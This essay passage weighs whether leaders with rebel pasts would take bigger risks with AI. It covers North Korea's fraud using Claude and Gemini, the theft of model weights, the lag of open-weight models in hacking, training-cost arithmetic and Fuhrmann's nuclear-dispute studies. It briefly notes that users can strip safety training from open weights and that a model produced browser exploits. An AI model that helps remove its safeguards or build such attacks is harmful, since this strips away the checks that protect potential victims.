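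These claims come from state media, and outsiders have not confirmed how well the weapons work. The claims are plausible, though, because a program that recognises a tank or ship in a camera image can run on a small, cheap chip, and soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine use drones with similar features. Building such a program has little in common with building a frontier model.

North Korea's best-documented use of AI is to commit fraud with other countries' models. Thousands of its citizens work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay to the government. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of them were using its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the job, even though they could barely write code or professional English without it. In January 2025 Google had reported that North Korean hackers used its Gemini models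 to research targets and help write malicious software, and that other North Koreans used the models to draft cover letters. These reports cover only the accounts that the companies noticed.

Getting chips is the main obstacle to anything bigger. Since December 2017, United Nations sanctions have banned sales of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips, to North Korea. Smuggling is possible, and Russia has made it easier by ending the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions. But North Korean buyers would have to compete with much richer Chinese companies for smuggled chips. There is no reliable public estimate of how many chips North Korea has.

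Electricity is another limit. By South Korean estimates, North Korea generates about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of just under three gigawatts. The AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi would need five gigawatts.

A trained model, however, is a set of files, and North Korea is good at stealing files. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. If they copied a frontier model from the company that built it, they would have the model without owning the chips needed to train it. They would still need chips to run it, but far fewer. A remote worker with a false name and a company login might make such a theft easier. For many purposes North Korea doesn't need to steal a model, because several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs.

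North Korea is therefore more likely to misuse or steal AI than to compete at the frontier. Kim Jong Un has to decide how boldly to use what he can copy, rather than how much safety to give up for speed, because he has no frontier programme. So far, hacking has brought in billions of dollars without provoking a military response.

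## Would the findings matter more if AI spread to states led by former rebels?

The findings would matter more, because states led by former rebels resemble the ones in the rebel studies more closely than the United States and China do. But the findings would mainly help predict how leaders use AI, not whether they obtain it, since obtaining a model can take little money or courage. North Korea shows that a state can misuse AI it could never have built. Kim Jong Un was never a rebel, but several leaders of other poor states were.

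### Why are later adopters a closer parallel?

Of the 41 leaders whom Fuhrmann and Horowitz list as pursuing nuclear weapons, only Roosevelt did so entirely before any country had one. All the former rebels on the list pursued them mostly or entirely after another state had them. The nuclear study is therefore mostly about catching up, and its closest AI parallel is a government deciding whether to obtain a capability that the leading states already have.

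These countries also more closely resemble those in the data. The nuclear sample includes many poor and autocratic states, under both former rebels and other leaders. It probably includes some states that former rebels lead today, such as Uganda, which Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986, and Eritrea, where Isaias Afwerki took charge in the early 1990s. Yet neither man is on the list of leaders who sought the bomb. Their countries had no realistic way to build one, whatever risks they were willing to take.

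AI partly removes that obstacle, but it does so for cautious leaders too. Starting a bomb programme was dangerous, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody punishes a government for doing so. A leader's rebel past would then do little to predict whether a state has AI, though it might still help predict whether the state attacks with it. The studies of disputes are a better guide to attacks, though they found a smaller effect.

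The nuclear parallel would be closer if the leading states restricted dangerous models and punished governments that obtained them anyway, because getting such a model would then require the kind of defiance that getting a bomb did.

### Which former rebels are in power?

Paul Kagame took command of the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army, in October 1990, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an admiring birthday tribute. He was still president on October 27, 2026, when he appointed three senior officials of a new National AI Agency, according to an allAfrica news report also titled *Rwanda*. Africa Confidential's *Yoweri Kaguta Museveni* shows that Museveni was in office in November 2026. The other six leaders in the table held power in 2025, but some may have left since.

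| State | Leader | Rebel past | In office as of | AI, drones and surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Paul Kagame | Commanded a rebel army from 1990 | October 2026 | Delivery drones, a learning assistant built on Claude |
| Uganda | Yoweri Museveni | Led a guerrilla war, 1981–86 | November 2026 | Huawei street cameras with facial recognition |
| Eritrea | Isaias Afwerki | Led a war of independence from Ethiopia | 2025 | No publicly known AI programme |
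| Syria | Ahmed al-Sharaa | Led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024 | 2025 | Small attack drones from the rebellion |
| Afghanistan | Hibatullah Akhundzada | Led the Taliban insurgency from 2016 | 2025 | About 90,000 cameras in Kabul, with facial recognition |
| Ethiopia | Abiy Ahmed | Joined an armed movement as a teenager in 1991 | 2025 | Foreign armed drones, a state AI institute |
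| South Sudan | Salva Kiir | Guerrilla commander in Sudan | 2025 | Israeli surveillance drones and cameras in the capital |
| Zimbabwe | Emmerson Mnangagwa | Saboteur against white minority rule in the 1960s | 2025 | A 2018 agreement with a Chinese facial recognition company |

The list is incomplete, partly because coup plotters also count as rebels. In Guinea-Bissau, the army seized power in November 2025. Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau delays elections for two years to 2028* (2026) reports that General Horta N'Tam still leads the country a year later. He had rebel experience before taking office if he helped plan the coup, but not if other officers chose him afterwards.

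The list of states led by former rebels also changes. Gustavo Petro, once a member of the M-19 guerrillas, left Colombia's presidency in August 2026. LatinAmerican Post's *Colombia Watches Disarmed Fighters Test a Hardline President’s Peace Promise* (2026) names Abelardo de la Espriella as his elected successor. Museveni is 82, and his son, who runs Uganda's military, has been trying to succeed him. If his son became president, Uganda would probably drop off the list.

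Most of this technology helps governments watch or fight people inside their own borders. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials read the messages of an opposition politician, which Huawei denied. In January 2022 an Ethiopian drone strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced people in Tigray. The studies of disputes and bombs did not measure repression or civil war. Kim's finding on mass killing is more relevant, but it covers only revolutionary leaders.

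Buying the equipment is also weak evidence of boldness, because many governments not led by former rebels own similar cameras and drones. Niger, for example, ordered Turkish armed drones under an elected president, before the coup of 2023.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The error ranges around those two scores overlap slightly, so the estimate of the gap is imprecise.

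In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

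Some estimates are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that they trail by six to seven months in hacking. A joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found another open-weight model, Kimi K3, well below the newest frontier models at hacking. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the gap would be nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that some private tests run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

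A half-year delay matters less to a government that wants to hack a poorly defended neighbour than it does in a race to build the best model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Later adopters still depend on companies that choose to publish their models, and the leading open models in these tests are Chinese. If Beijing stopped the releases, these governments would keep the models they had already downloaded but fall further behind.

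### What still limits these states?

Running a model costs much less than building one. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Larger campaigns would need many such runs, as well as people who could choose targets and fix failures.

Even training a model may cost less than one would expect. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose a government rents 1,000 H100 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. The run would take

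$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 1.45 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 168\ \text{days}$$

At $2 an hour per chip, that is about $8 million, which Rwanda's government could probably afford. But this covers only the final run, not the staff, data and failed experiments before it. Larger models need far more. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations. A one-gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, more than Rwanda's annual economic output.

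A shortage of skills is therefore probably a tighter limit than the price of one training run. KT Press' *Rwanda Could Gain $360 Million From AI, Study Finds* (2026) describes an index that ranks Rwanda 47th of 56 Commonwealth countries for how ready its young people are to benefit from AI. Fast mobile internet covers almost the whole population, but electricity reaches only 72 percent. The index covers people aged 15 to 29, so it is weak evidence of whether the state could recruit a few dozen capable engineers. That would be enough for a small hacking unit, which could also hire foreigners.

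Rwanda's government is trying to fill the gap. About 70 percent of the substantive content of its 2023 AI policy is about skills, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance*, which also predicts that most of the country's robots and self-driving vehicles will come from abroad. Kagame has also sought foreign partners. KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026) reports that he co-chairs a United Nations-backed commission on AI with the head of the American software company Salesforce. He doesn't seem to put independence above everything else, although de Gaulle also accepted foreign help.

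### Would rivals suspect a former rebel's AI programme?

A rebel past may also change how other governments treat a leader. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, proposed that governments use a leader's rebel past to guess the purpose of a nuclear programme when they cannot tell, since the same plants can make fuel or bombs. Former rebels resemble the popular image of a leader who breaks rules to get a bomb. The paper is a conference draft that does not appear to have been published in a journal, so its results are provisional.

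He studied 31 states with at least one plant that could make bomb material, from 1945 to 2000, leaving out the years after a state had openly tested a bomb. Neighbours and major powers were three times as likely to start a dispute with such a state if its leader was a former rebel. After he controlled for the balance of power, trade, regime type, earlier disputes and other factors, they were 67 percent more likely to do so.

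Once he included the controls, states that had tried to reassure others by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty were about as likely to face a dispute as those that had not. But his standard errors are also consistent with the treaty cutting the odds of a dispute by up to 45 percent or raising them by up to 60 percent, so this is weak evidence that promises fail to prevent disputes.

The link to nuclear suspicion is also uncertain. Fuhrmann observed disputes and inferred what governments believed. Every target in his sample had nuclear capacity, so he could not check whether governments treat former rebels just as harshly when the rebels' states have no such capacity. If they do, nuclear capacity does not explain the harsh treatment. He also looked at 40 cases, each a pair of states in a given year, in which one government attacked the other's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it.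 Under his main coding rules, which excluded 21 of these cases, the rebel effect was not statistically significant. It became significant when he added Israel's plans to bomb Pakistan's nuclear facilities.

Governments could misread AI programmes even more easily than nuclear ones, because the same model can help with schoolwork and with hacking. But any country can download a model, so a rival learns almost nothing from knowing that it has one. A large computing cluster under military control would be more like an enrichment plant, which is rare and hard to hide. A suspicious supplier might respond to such a cluster by refusing to sell chips instead of threatening force.

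Fuhrmann found no significant effect of a rebel past among states that were already rivals. That probably applies to Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose government accuses Kagame of backing the M23 rebels who captured the city of Goma in 2025. Congo's leaders already have reason to distrust a Rwandan AI programme, regardless of Kagame's own past as a rebel.

### When would a rebel past be useful evidence?

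A rebel past would be most informative about a leader who can get a dangerous AI capability, personally controls its use and faces few outside checks. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the leader's taste for risk is less likely to affect what happens.

A government has access in this sense only if AI lets it do serious harm that it could not easily do before, such as shutting down another country's electricity supply. Owning a chatbot or a camera network is not enough. Open models are making the hacking more feasible, but a successful test on a simulated network does not show that a small security service could carry out such an attack.

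A president's background is a poor guide to the state's risk-taking if the president doesn't personally control attacks, for example because officers or hired hackers can launch them on their own. Museveni's son runs the military, which may give the family direct control, but it also means Museveni is not the only person whose judgement matters.

Outside checks include allies, aid donors, suppliers and the threat of retaliation. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Nobody can do this with open weights, as AISI points out, and users can often remove the safety training. Hidden attacks weaken the other checks too, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

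If all three conditions held in many states, the statistics would be more useful than they are for two superpowers. If each of ten leaders had, to invent a figure, a 2 percent chance of ordering a major AI-enabled attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 18 percent. If a rebel past raised each leader's chance by half, as it did for disputes, the chance of at least one attack would be 26 percent. Nobody knows whether the increase would carry over, but a difference of that size would matter to anyone planning defences.

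A leader's conduct in office is still better evidence where it exists. Kagame has been president since 2000, and his policy in Congo is better evidence of the risks he accepts than his command of a rebel army in 1990. Al-Sharaa had a much shorter record when he took over Syria, so his past was more useful at first. It suggested he would be confrontational, but in his first year he sought good relations with Washington and did not answer Israeli air strikes with force.
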